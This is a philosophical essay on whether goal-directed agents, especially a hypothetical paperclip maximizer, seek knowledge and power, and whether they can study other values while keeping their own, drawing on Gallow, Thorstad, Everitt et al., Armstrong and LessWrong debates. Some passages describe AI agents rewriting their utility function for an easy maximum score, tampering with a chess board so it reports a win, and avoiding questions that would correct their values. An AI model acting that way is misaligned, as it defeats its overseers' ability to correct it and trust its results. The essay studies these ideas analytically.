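Sia then maximizes expected utility. Each world's description includes what she did, so she can care about her acts as well as their results. For example, if she wants to calculate digits of pi, she may strongly dislike stopping, no matter what she might gain from a break.

Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every set of desires she might have has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses all her preferences between acts. So if she has to choose between enhancing her mind and leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

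When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, it can be more likely to choose some than others. An act that is certain to produce one particular world has that world's utility, which may be very high or very low. If an act could produce any of a hundred worlds, its expected utility is an average of their utilities, which will usually be close to the middle. The certain act is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. Gallow shows that when the utilities follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

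He doubts that this favours cognitive enhancement. He thinks enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she will choose once her mind has improved. This seems to depend on the case, since an agent with three unmarked buttons leaves less to chance if it reads their wiring diagram.

In the ore example, the free test is worth 0.88 tonnes to both the maximizer and its mirror image, the saboteur. This seems to conflict with the mirror-image argument, but that argument compares complete plans, such as running the test, then digging if the result is positive and melting scrap otherwise. The maximizer prefers this plan to melting scrap straight away, by 4.88 tonnes to 4, and the saboteur has the opposite preference. But the saboteur can run the same test and dig after a negative result instead. The test is valuable to both because each can use the result to decide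 what to do.

An AI Alignment Forum commenter objected that the cases in Gallow's draft leave out acts that put Sia in a better position to choose later, and argued that instrumental convergence is about exactly such acts. The commenter described a world with a thousand variables and a million time steps, in which an agent could first build up its intelligence, technology and resources and then use them. The commenter expected most random agents to begin by building them up.

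Gallow replied that he had considered sequences of choices and found that Sia tends to favour acts that give her more choices later. An early act that opens up more choices is the first step in more plans, so it has more chances of belonging to the best one. But those plans may leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be the best. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the commenter's world.

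In the ore example, suppose that each number comes at random from the same bell curve, and that each world records whether Sia ran the test, what it showed, what she did next and whether there was ore. She will then run the free test about 52 per cent of the time. Four plans begin with the test and two skip it, but each of the four spreads its probability over more possible worlds.

Tarsney's assumptions give a higher figure. His random agents care only about final outcomes, so whether they ran a test along the way does not in itself matter to them. With the same bell curve, about 19 per cent of them gain from the free test. The rest neither gain nor lose and toss a coin, so about 59 per cent of all the agents run it.

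Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent, or high utilities to be as common as low ones, so his results also cover a population in which nearly everyone is easy to please. But his main model leaves out agents who like or dislike an act for its own sake. He considers them only briefly, suggesting that someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires should think an aversion to seeking power as likely as an attraction to it. Such agents might then still seek power more often than not. The 52 per cent figure fits this suggestion, but it is barely more than half.

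If running the test uses up a gram of something that every agent would rather keep, the indifferent agents in Tarsney's model all decline, and the share that runs the test falls from 59 per cent to 19. In Gallow's model the share stays close to 52 per cent, because almost none of the agents were indifferent. An observer who knew nothing of the agent's goal could not confidently predict in either model that it would run this test. The observer could be more confident that an agent would seek knowledge with many uses, like the wiring diagram, because almost every agent in Tarsney's model would give up something for it.

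### From helping to seeking

An agent might not seek something that would be useful to have. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money and might well fail.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws the same distinction in Bostrom's thesis. The first claim is that certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

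Arguments about catastrophe depend on the still stronger claim that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the informal arguments nor a leading formal one establishes this claim.

The same distinction applies to knowledge. Good's theorem covers only the usefulness of free information. We can't conclude that an agent will seek information unless we also know what resources that would take and what else the agent could do. We can't conclude that it will seek knowledge at the expense of nearly everything else unless we know that it cares about little that the search would damage.

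Thorstad discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of what such a search might look like. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it induces tumours in every living human to test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad doubts that a capable system would read its instructions so narrowly. When he described the plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused on the grounds that the point of a cure is to save lives and prevent suffering. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more powerful agent would act, but it illustrates how an agent could value a piece of knowledge and still refuse some ways of getting it.

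The objection has less force against the paperclip maximizer, which has only one goal. It has no scruples to weigh against research, so it will do any research that it expects to yield more paperclips than other uses of the same resources, even if that research harms people.

Thorstad also questions what one can learn about an agent by counting possible goals. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues take an agent's values and shuffle them among the possible states of the world. They prove that, in a precise sense, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open. Thorstad replies that he would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most shuffles of his values favour a crime, because there are more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one.

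Learning may likewise be useful on most ways of assigning utilities to outcomes, but engineers don't pick a machine's goal at random. Thorstad argues that people want to know what artificial agents will do given the choices designers actually make, and they can't learn this from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers.

### Agents that refuse free evidence

Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximize expected utility. Some philosophers think other ways of choosing are also rational, and agents that use them sometimes refuse free evidence even when they have no wish to stay ignorant.

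The philosopher Lara Buchak described one such case in *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering* (2010). Her agents may be averse to risk in a way that expected utility doesn't allow, because they give extra weight to a gamble's worse results. Such an agent values a gamble by starting with the worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse agent uses a weight smaller than the probability itself, such as the probability squared, whereas an expected-utility maximizer uses the probability. An even chance of 10 tonnes or nothing is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 tonnes to the risk-averse agent, compared with 5 tonnes to the maximizer.

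Suppose a risk-averse machine of this kind faces the ore decision and can run a free test that is right 90 per cent of the time. Without the test, it melts scrap for a guaranteed 4 tonnes, because digging is worth only 0.3² × 10 = 0.9. A positive result would raise the probability of ore to about 0.79. Digging would then be worth about 0.63 × 10 = 6.3, so the machine would dig. After a negative result, it would melt scrap.

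Before it runs the test, the machine can work out where this will lead. It has a 27 per cent chance of 10 tonnes, a 66 per cent chance of 4 and a 7 per cent chance of nothing. It will get at least 4 tonnes with probability 0.93, and the further 6 with probability 0.27, so the test is a gamble worth

0.93² × 4 + 0.27² × 6 = 3.46 + 0.44 = 3.90 tonnes.

This is less than the 4 tonnes it can have for certain, so it refuses the test. It would even give up a little under 0.1 tonne of scrap to avoid seeing the result. An expected-utility maximizer would value the same test at 1.34 tonnes.

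The machine refuses the test because of the 7 per cent chance that a false positive will lead it to dig in an empty hill. It would accept a perfect test, which could never leave it with less than 4 tonnes. Buchak concludes that gathering more evidence isn't always instrumentally rational, because the risk of being misled can outweigh what the agent stands to gain.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that refusals like this count against the rule that produces them. The machine accepts a loss to stay ignorant because, before the test, it wants to melt scrap whatever the result, but it knows that after a positive result it will want to dig. Gallow describes two ways to handle such conflicts. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and plans around that, while a resolute agent picks the best overall plan and keeps to it. A resolute machine could look at the result and melt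 scrap anyway, so it would lose nothing by looking. The refusal therefore depends on the machine's inability to keep to a plan as well as on its attitude to risk.

Omohundro would expect a self-modifying machine to remove conflicts like this, just as it would remove circular preferences. Tarsney assumes in his own model that agents maximize expected utility, but he doubts arguments of this kind for that assumption.

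Agents with imprecise probabilities can also refuse free evidence. Such an agent has a range of probabilities for some events instead of a single number. Suppose a machine values each option by the lowest expected yield that its range of probabilities allows. It can take a guaranteed 4 tonnes or make a bet that yields 10 tonnes if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The bet has an expected yield of 5 tonnes, so the machine prefers it.

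A sealed crate, unconnected with the coin, may or may not contain iron. The machine has no idea which, so its probability for iron covers the whole range from 0 to 1. It can have a free and accurate report of only whether the two facts match (heads and iron, or tails and no iron). Heads is then exactly as probable as iron if they match, and as probable as no iron if they don't. Either way, the probability of heads comes to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the lowest expected yield of the bet is zero and the machine would take the 4 tonnes instead. It can foresee this, so it refuses the report and makes the bet.

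In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that Good's theorem does not carry over to the plausible decision rules for imprecise probabilities. But they accept part of the critics' reply, since they prefer rules that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require the agent to avoid it. One permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range. After the report, the bet is best if the probability of heads is above 0.4 and the certain 4 tonnes are best if it is below, so the machine may choose either. Because it can't be sure that it will still make the bet, it has some reason to avoid the report. But the rule also lets it listen to the report.

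## The case that an agent can study other values while keeping its own

Suppose a paperclip maximizer concludes that learning what its neighbours want will help it make more paperclips, even after accounting for the steel the research uses. Bugmaster's critics thought it could do this research, or study any other values, while still wanting paperclips.

### Research for the sake of paperclips

Everything Clippy chooses to do must pass the test from the 2013 thread, which is that it has to fit after the words "In order to maximize expected paperclips, I". Studying the Pebblesorters in order to trade with them passes whenever the trade is worth more to Clippy than the resources the study uses up.

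Suspending one's values is also an action, so Clippy can apply the same test to it. Suppose it could spend a year among the Pebblesorters either as it is or with its interest in paperclips switched off. With the interest off, it would have no reason to keep its factories running, guard its steel, or switch the interest back on afterward. It would have to learn a great deal more to make up for the lost paperclips. The critic saw no reason to expect any extra knowledge, since anthropologists learn about other cultures while keeping their own values.

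A maximizer could in principle have a reason to give up its goal. If the Pebblesorters offered to make a billion paperclips for any machine that sincerely came to love pebbles, and could check its sincerity, Clippy might well accept. But it would be changing its values to get the paperclips, so the case doesn't support the idea that research requires such a change.

Research on altered versions of Clippy itself looks harder. Bugmaster asked how the machine could know what a copy with other goals would do to its own program without letting the copy do it. The critic suggested three ways. Clippy could build a statistical model without running a copy, as an insurer does to estimate accident rates, and the critic expected this to yield the most information for the computing time. Clippy could also run a full copy in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer from which the copy can't affect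 the original's software. Or it could let the copy deliberate and halt the simulation at the moment of decision.

Clippy can see what a halted copy chose but not how the choice turned out, and Bugmaster pointed out that an engineer testing a faster design needs to see the result. A sandboxed copy can carry out its choice. Bugmaster also stressed that Clippy would only be experimenting, with no commitment to imitate what it saw. This concedes that Clippy can watch a staple-lover at work without starting to want staples. It doesn't settle whether the barriers would hold in a real system.

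Ordinary chess programs already do something similar on a small scale. To choose a move for White, a program predicts Black's replies by searching for the ones that are worst for White, so it represents Black's goal only as the negative of White's. It may do this millions of times in one game without ever starting to play for Black.

### Agents that would change their goals

The preface argument assumes that Clippy judges every option by the goal it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form and finds that it fails for agents that judge their options differently. In the paper's model, an agent can change any part of its program. At each step, it chooses both an action in the world and the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or utility function it will use at the next step.

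The paper compares three agents. A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and takes into account that a changed version of itself will act differently. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect what it does later.

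Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose it has ten games left, counts a win as 1 and anything else as 0, and expects to win six. If it types the command, it will have no reason to play well and will win only one game, by luck.

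| Agent | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it changes its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |

The realistic agent foresees nine games without a win and counts them as losses because it still uses the old scale. The hedonistic agent foresees ten perfect scores. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing as well as before, so it may accidentally wreck its own goal.

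Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later switches to will also be best by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Suppose the agent considers a successor policy that would do worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the successor's expected score is lower than the current policy's, so the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

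The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to compute faster. But in this model, no series of edits leads a realistic agent to a policy that is worse for making paperclips, because it judges every edit by the same original standard. This counters Bugmaster's argument that a Clippy willing to delete a useless test from its goals was only a small step from experimenting with different motives.

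The hedonistic agent is close to the machine Bugmaster described at the start of the thread, which finds no objectively best goal and settles on the easiest one. His prediction is right for some possible machines, and Everitt and colleagues warn that agents designed to maximize their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, would have an incentive to switch to an easier goal. But the realistic agent can read and rewrite its program just as freely, so the difference between the two agents can't come from access to their own code.

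Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original standard. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, which a real agent often wouldn't know, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess program might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the board so that it always reports a win.

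### Asking about one's own values

An agent that judges its future by its present values may also refuse to learn what its values should be. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a deliberately absurd example. An agent that is supposed to learn its values from people thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a person which it should value before it acts.

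The agent's present values are divided, so a cake and a death are each worth 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for a score of 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values, or to hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking scores 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask. Good's theorem doesn't apply, even though the answer is free, because the answer would change the utility function the agent acts on.

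Armstrong treats this as a design error, and to fix it he first has the agent score each outcome by the values that are correct in that outcome. Asking then leads either to one cake, worth 1, or to three deaths, worth 3. The average is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks. In effect, it has one stable goal, to do whatever turns out to be right, and a question about its values becomes a question of fact that it can investigate without suspending that goal.

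The remedy fails if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake", because asking is then worth only 1 and the agent goes back to avoiding the question. Armstrong adds further conditions to handle this case. He also describes an "indifferent" agent that pursues one goal until a moment its programmers choose and another goal afterwards, and that gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change.

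A paperclip maximizer doesn't doubt what it should want, so it doesn't need any of these devices. It can ask what its goal is, where the goal came from and which lines of code contain it. It has reason to avoid a question only if it expects the answer to turn it away from paperclips.

### Other agents' goals as data

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what an agent does in each situation, and the agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches what an agent does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Biologists have since used the method to understand animal behaviour, and engineers have used it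 to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to define.

The observer needs a record of behaviour and a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's choices depend on its rewards. In a common model, the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one, and makes this mistake less often when more is at stake. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value.

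Suppose Clippy watches a stranger choose repeatedly between a load of pebbles and a load of steel, and the stranger takes the pebbles nine times in ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so under the standard model the pebbles are worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to the stranger than the steel. Clippy stores this value and uses it to decide how many pebbles to offer in a trade. Clippy's own utility function is separate and still counts paperclips.

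This procedure models values without adopting them, and it is simple enough to inspect at every step. Engineers often go on to build a machine that pursues the inferred reward function, usually because they want it to serve the people it learned from, but the inference does not require this further step.

### What behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell already acknowledged that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. If the stranger always takes the pebbles and never makes a mistake, Clippy can tell that the stranger values pebbles more than steel, but not how much more.

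In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) found a deeper problem that arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They treat an agent's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer must infer both from the behaviour alone.

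Suppose a stranger always takes pebbles rather than steel. The stranger may value pebbles at 1 and steel at 0, and pick whatever is worth more. Or the stranger may value pebbles at −1 and steel at 0, and always pick whatever is worth less. Or the stranger may value both at 0 and take pebbles out of habit. All three explanations fit everything the stranger does, so watching for longer won't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour given those rewards, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the behaviour regardless.

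Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't show whether they love a thing or loathe it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the strange explanations are among the simplest, because anyone who has a program for the behaviour can produce the creature of habit, the perfect chooser or the perfectly perverse one by adding a few lines. Every sensible account of a person also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the rewards and the planner are both reversed.

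Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, more loosely, that a sensible account of a human being will be longer than the strange ones, because it has to include a mass of detail about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers can sway what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more with chocolate than with wine. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

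One critic on LessWrong replied that the same argument would imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find the laws of physics, which few people believe. The laws and the starting state of the universe together produce its history, so a law that merely lists everything that happens would also fit that history and be little longer. The critic also said that a sensible account of a person may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning the behaviour, whereas dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further task. He also pointed again to the reversed twin, and neither side persuaded the other. The critic's second point weakens the claim about length, but the twin is a problem even if no account is shorter than the sensible one.

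Other researchers have tried to make only modest assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that she is rational apart from random slips can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how simulated agents with various biases plan. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar settings. In one version they also assumed that it is close to rational, and in another they gave the network some tasks where the rewards were known. Learning how an agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned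 imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by much more than the learning improved it.

Bias can help an observer. In one case from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is. But an observer who doesn't know that the person is an optimist will draw the wrong conclusion from the choice.

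Some biases limit what an observer can infer about an agent's values, even when the observer knows about them. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that agents discount future rewards exponentially, by a constant proportion for each unit of time. People often don't. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they typically choose to wait the extra day, but once the 30 days have passed, some take the $100. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that when agents discount in other ways, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify what would be best for them.

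This problem matters more to an agent that wants to help another than to one that only wants to predict it. If Clippy knew what the stranger would do in every situation, it could trade without knowing whether the stranger loves pebbles or perversely takes what it loathes. In practice, Clippy will have seen only some of the stranger's choices. Suppose it is considering teaching the stranger to choose more wisely. A wiser pebble-lover would gather more pebbles, but a stranger that stopped taking what it loathes would start competing for the steel. To predict which would happen, Clippy would have to make assumptions about the stranger's rationality.

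The same limit affects agents that study themselves, some more than others. By hypothesis, Clippy's program contains a separate utility function and planner, and Clippy can read both. People have to infer much of what they want from what they do and feel, so Bugmaster's doubt about whether they know their own fundamental values is reasonable. But setting those values aside would not help people identify them, because a person with no assumptions about what is worth wanting would have even less to infer them from.

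### Interpreters and their own values

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). An interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language. What the speaker says depends on what she believes and what her words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. If she says a certain sentence whenever it rains, it may mean "It is raining", or it may mean "The sun is out" if she is always wrong about the weather.

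Davidson's answer was the principle of charity. The interpreter should read the speaker as being right, by the interpreter's own view of the world, wherever this is plausible. He later gave the example of a companion who sees a ketch sail by and admires the handsome "yawl". If the light is good and the companion's eyesight is sound, the listener will do better to suppose that he uses "yawl" for ketches than that he is mistaken about what is in front of him. The listener can still find mistakes, but only against a background of agreement.

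He extended this to values in *Expressing Evaluations* (1984). To work out what strangers want, an interpreter must start by assuming that they care about many of the things she would care about in their place. Davidson thinks no more scientific method could replace this assumption, because without it she can't begin. The perverse reading of the pebble-taker shows why, since it fits all the facts and only charity rules it out. Charity is therefore a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for.

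If Davidson is right, suspending one's own values to understand someone else's would be self-defeating, because an interpreter relies on her own values to work out what others value. Bugmaster worried that he could imagine Clippy only by analogy with himself, but on Davidson's view everyone has to start that way. An interpreter who stops there may credit strangers with more of her own outlook than they have. To avoid this, she has to correct her interpretation as evidence comes in, and she needs her own values for that too.

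Davidson held, as part of his principle of charity, that if an interpreter can't find beliefs in a creature's behaviour that are largely consistent, and true by her own standards, she has no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. Something similar should hold for values, because if a creature's values differed from the interpreter's at every point, she would have no grounds for calling them values. Davidson's argument therefore supports the view that an agent can study other values without suspending its own, but only as far as the two sets of values overlap.

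A paperclip maximizer and a human disagree about what is ultimately worth having, but they have a fair amount of common ground. They can agree that steel is hard and that a locked door obstructs anyone who wants to get through it. Because so many terminal goals call for the same means, a human could watch the maximizer buy ore, repair a furnace and bargain over electricity, and understand nearly all of it before working out what the ore was for. The maximizer could understand a human steel merchant in the same way. It is less clear whether agreement about means is enough for one to interpret the other, since Davidson gave no measure of how much an interpreter and a speaker have to share.

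A completely alien agent would share neither an interpreter's values nor her means of pursuing them, and it would have no beliefs that she could recognise. One could conclude, with Davidson, that it has no values to understand, or suspect that the interpreter has failed to find them. Either way, suspending her own values would not help her, because she would then have nothing to compare the agent with. She could still use statistics on its movements to predict them, as people predict the weather.

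### Following a practice without sharing it

Bernard Williams described someone who does more than predict how other people will act but doesn't adopt their values. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he discussed what philosophers call thick ethical concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage. These concepts describe acts, because some acts count as treachery and others plainly don't. They also guide action, because people who use the concept of treachery see an act's treachery as a reason not to do it.

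Williams imagined an observer living among people with thick concepts unlike her own. She can learn to use their words as they do, and can predict what they will say about a case new to them all. For example, she may know that they will call a certain marriage shameful, and why, but see nothing wrong with it herself. She understands the concept but doesn't live by it. Many ethnographers and historians seem to fit this description, which is the best evidence from ordinary life that someone can understand a value without sharing it.

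Williams added that the observer has to grasp in imagination what the people who use the local word care about. If she treats the word as merely an odd way of sorting neutral facts, she won't be able to predict how they will apply it to new cases.

The Pebblesorters seem to be an exception. They quarrel endlessly over which heaps are correct, and readers of the parable notice that the heaps the Pebblesorters accept contain a prime number of pebbles. An observer who has noticed this can predict that they will eventually reject a heap of 91 (7 × 13), perhaps before they reach that verdict themselves. She needs no feeling for which heaps are correct. But this works only because a simple neutral rule happens to match their verdicts, and nobody has found such a rule for "shameful" or "cruel".

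To understand human values, then, Williams's observer needs imagination as well as data. He thinks she can use it while keeping her own values, just as a reader can follow a jealous character's reasoning without becoming jealous. But she is human and knows from her own life what it is to be ashamed or betrayed, whereas Clippy has no such experience. John McDowell and David Pearce both think that an outsider like Clippy could not grasp what others care about.

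## The case that understanding other values means setting one's own aside

A machine that has only ever cared about paperclips may miss something when it studies people who care about each other. Several writers have thought that it could learn what it was missing only by giving up its own values or taking on others. For Bugmaster, the missing knowledge was what an agent can learn about its own values; for the philosopher David Pearce, it was what it is like to suffer; and for the philosopher John McDowell, it was how people decide which acts to call cruel.

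### Examining one's own values

Bugmaster's Pebblesorter approves of its own concern for heaps because it has no other standard to judge by. It would approve of any goal it had, however arbitrary, so its approval is no evidence that the goal is good.

The Pebblesorters' story, told by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), seems at first to support Bugmaster. The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct. Two of their countries once fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19 and even the more stubborn side gave way. A human reader can work out that correct heaps are prime and that 1,957 is not, since it equals 19 × 103, but the Pebblesorters never state this rule. A summary reprinted in LessWrong's 2012 rerun of the story describes them as a society that doesn't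 understand what its values are.

Yet the Pebblesorters learn a good deal about their values without ever setting them aside. An early leader called Biko declared heaps of 91 correct, and his followers built many of them. Over several centuries, the best-educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all these heaps. A Pebblesorter could also find the general rule by comparing the heaps that everybody accepts with those that everybody rejects. Its concern for heaps gives it an excellent reason to do this, because the rule would settle the disputes about large heaps. An outside view doesn't guarantee finding the rule, since one human reader of the story admitted to not noticing that the correct heaps were prime until somebody else mentioned it.

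An agent can therefore keep its values while it finds out what they are. Bugmaster has a stronger case about whether a value is worth having, because the agent then has to rely on the standard it is trying to assess. But suspending its values wouldn't help, because it needs some other value to check the doubtful one against. As his critic pointed out, people judge pebble-sorting by human values, and an observer with no values would have no reason to rank happiness above pebbles.

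The Pebblesorters overlook this when they think about artificial minds. Most of them are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see which heaps are correct. They believe that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would eventually have noticed its error and changed its goal to a more reasonable size, such as 101 or 103. But those sizes are reasonable only to someone who already prefers prime heaps. Bugmaster made a very similar prediction about a machine that could read its own code.

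One commenter in the 2013 thread still hoped to find a standard that doesn't presuppose anyone's values. The commenter imagined two tribes, one that likes blue things and one that likes red. Each tribe would call it progress to paint every hammer its own colour, and each would be arguing in a circle. The commenter suggested that coherence might be a fairer test, because it isn't a moral value. Another commenter answered that anyone who counts coherence and ignores colour has already favoured some values over others. The test also excludes very little, since a wish for as many paperclips as possible is perfectly coherent, and more so than what most people want.

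People have several values and can use one to criticise another. A woman who values both loyalty and honesty may decide that her loyalty to a dishonest employer was a mistake. She never has to set all her values aside at once. Clippy has a single terminal goal, so it has no other value with which to criticise that goal. Humans therefore seem better able than Clippy to criticise their own values, although Bugmaster thought that humans were stuck with theirs and that a machine able to read itself could escape its own.

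He may still be right that values distort what an agent notices about itself. He suspected "at least some chilling effect". For example, a man who prides himself on his generosity may be slow to notice that he gives only when others are watching. It would help him to care more about the truth, or to ask a frank friend. If he stopped caring about anything, he would lose his motive to examine himself along with his motive to flatter himself.

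### Feeling what another feels

Pearce, who campaigns for the abolition of suffering through biotechnology, made a different case in another LessWrong discussion in 2013, where he and Yudkowsky argued about whether a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could understand human suffering and cause it anyway. A commenter who defended Pearce explained his reasoning that nobody can fully understand pain without feeling it, or feel it without being strongly moved by it. On this reasoning, a maximizer that fully understood the pain it caused would want to stop.

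This leaves a gap, because a motive to end one's own pain isn't yet a motive to end anyone else's. Pearce filled the gap by treating selfishness as a kind of error. He said each person seems to be at the centre of the universe because natural selection favoured minds that see things that way. In his example, Jane goes on drinking tonight although tomorrow she will have a stronger wish not to have a hangover. She also eats a burger although the cow had a stronger wish to live. According to Pearce, she gives in to the weaker preference in both cases because it is more vivid to her, and an ideally rational agent would satisfy the stronger one. Someone objected that the two cases are different. Jane will have the hangover herself, so she gets more of what she wants by avoiding it, but what she wants need not depend on the cow's preference.

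Pearce also pointed to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He argued that a person who felt everyone's pain in this way couldn't run a death camp, because hurting others would be like hurting himself. This is plausible, but such a person could also protect himself by looking away, so his condition gives him a reason to avoid feeling others' pain but not necessarily to prevent it.

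Yudkowsky replied that Clippy could learn everything about happiness and suffering that affects the number of paperclips, without having anything like pleasure or pain in its own design. It could trace how a human brain produces these feelings and predict what people will do because of them, including which papers philosophers will write about how hard the feelings are to describe. Nothing it learned later would surprise it. He added that if understanding a feeling meant obeying it, Pearce could not understand a paperclip maximizer with feelings without starting to make paperclips himself.

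Pearce doubted that any feeling could make paperclips matter the way pleasure and pain do. "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" he asked. If he is right, Yudkowsky's comparison fails, because there is no paperclip feeling to understand. But his argument doesn't rule out the original Clippy, which can go on maximizing paperclips even if nothing matters to it in Pearce's sense.

Several commenters thought the two sides were using the word "understand" differently. Understanding someone may mean being able to predict them. It may also include knowing what their experiences are like, and some people add caring about those experiences. One commenter was willing to accept that "understand" ordinarily includes knowing what the experiences are like, but thought that including caring was a stretch. Another said that psychopaths read others well and use what they learn to manipulate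 them, but remain unmoved. Pearce granted that a psychopath may predict his victims better than they can predict themselves, and that he knows they suffer. But Pearce said the psychopath is missing part of the truth because he doesn't represent their suffering from the inside.

Pearce used the example of bats to explain what was missing. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that an objective account of how bats find their way by echoes would not tell us what echolocation is like for the bat. Pearce thought that anyone who doesn't know what it is like is ignorant of a fact about the world, even if they can predict every turn the bat makes. By the same reasoning, he thought a machine that doesn't know what agony is like lacks some basic knowledge, and he saw no reason to call it superintelligent.

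This is a fair answer to the charge that Pearce had only changed the meaning of a word. Most people would agree that a surgeon who has never felt pain doesn't know what her patients go through, however well she predicts when they will cry out. But the bat example supports only half of what Pearce needs, because a person who learned what it is like to hunt moths by echo wouldn't start wanting to eat moths.

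The step from knowing to wanting is more tempting with pain, because Pearce holds that agony is disturbing in itself. A blood donor in the discussion replied that the needle hurts but doesn't disturb him. Neurologists have also described pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with certain brain injuries report that something hurts but don't seem to mind. Pearce could answer that these people feel pain without suffering. But then suffering is by definition something a person minds, so it is trivially true that nobody can suffer without minding.

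Clippy needs to know whether feeling another's suffering would get it more paperclips. One commenter asked when someone who feels another's suffering would be better at reducing it than someone who measures it and calculates what would lower the measurement. Pearce's defender replied that knowing why people act as they do makes it easier to predict what they would do in new situations. This is right, but an agent can know why without feeling anything. If Clippy knew in enough detail how brains produce pain, it could work out what would happen in a new situation. The feeling would improve its predictions only where its knowledge of the mechanism was incomplete. Everyone who studies people today has incomplete knowledge of the mechanism, and asking how they would feel themselves often helps them.

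Clippy might manage well even with an incomplete account. Another commenter imagined a Clippy that is bad with machinery but good with people. It works as a psychotherapist and life coach in a village, where people make paperclips by hand in return for its advice. This Clippy understands people well enough to do its job, though all it wants is paperclips.

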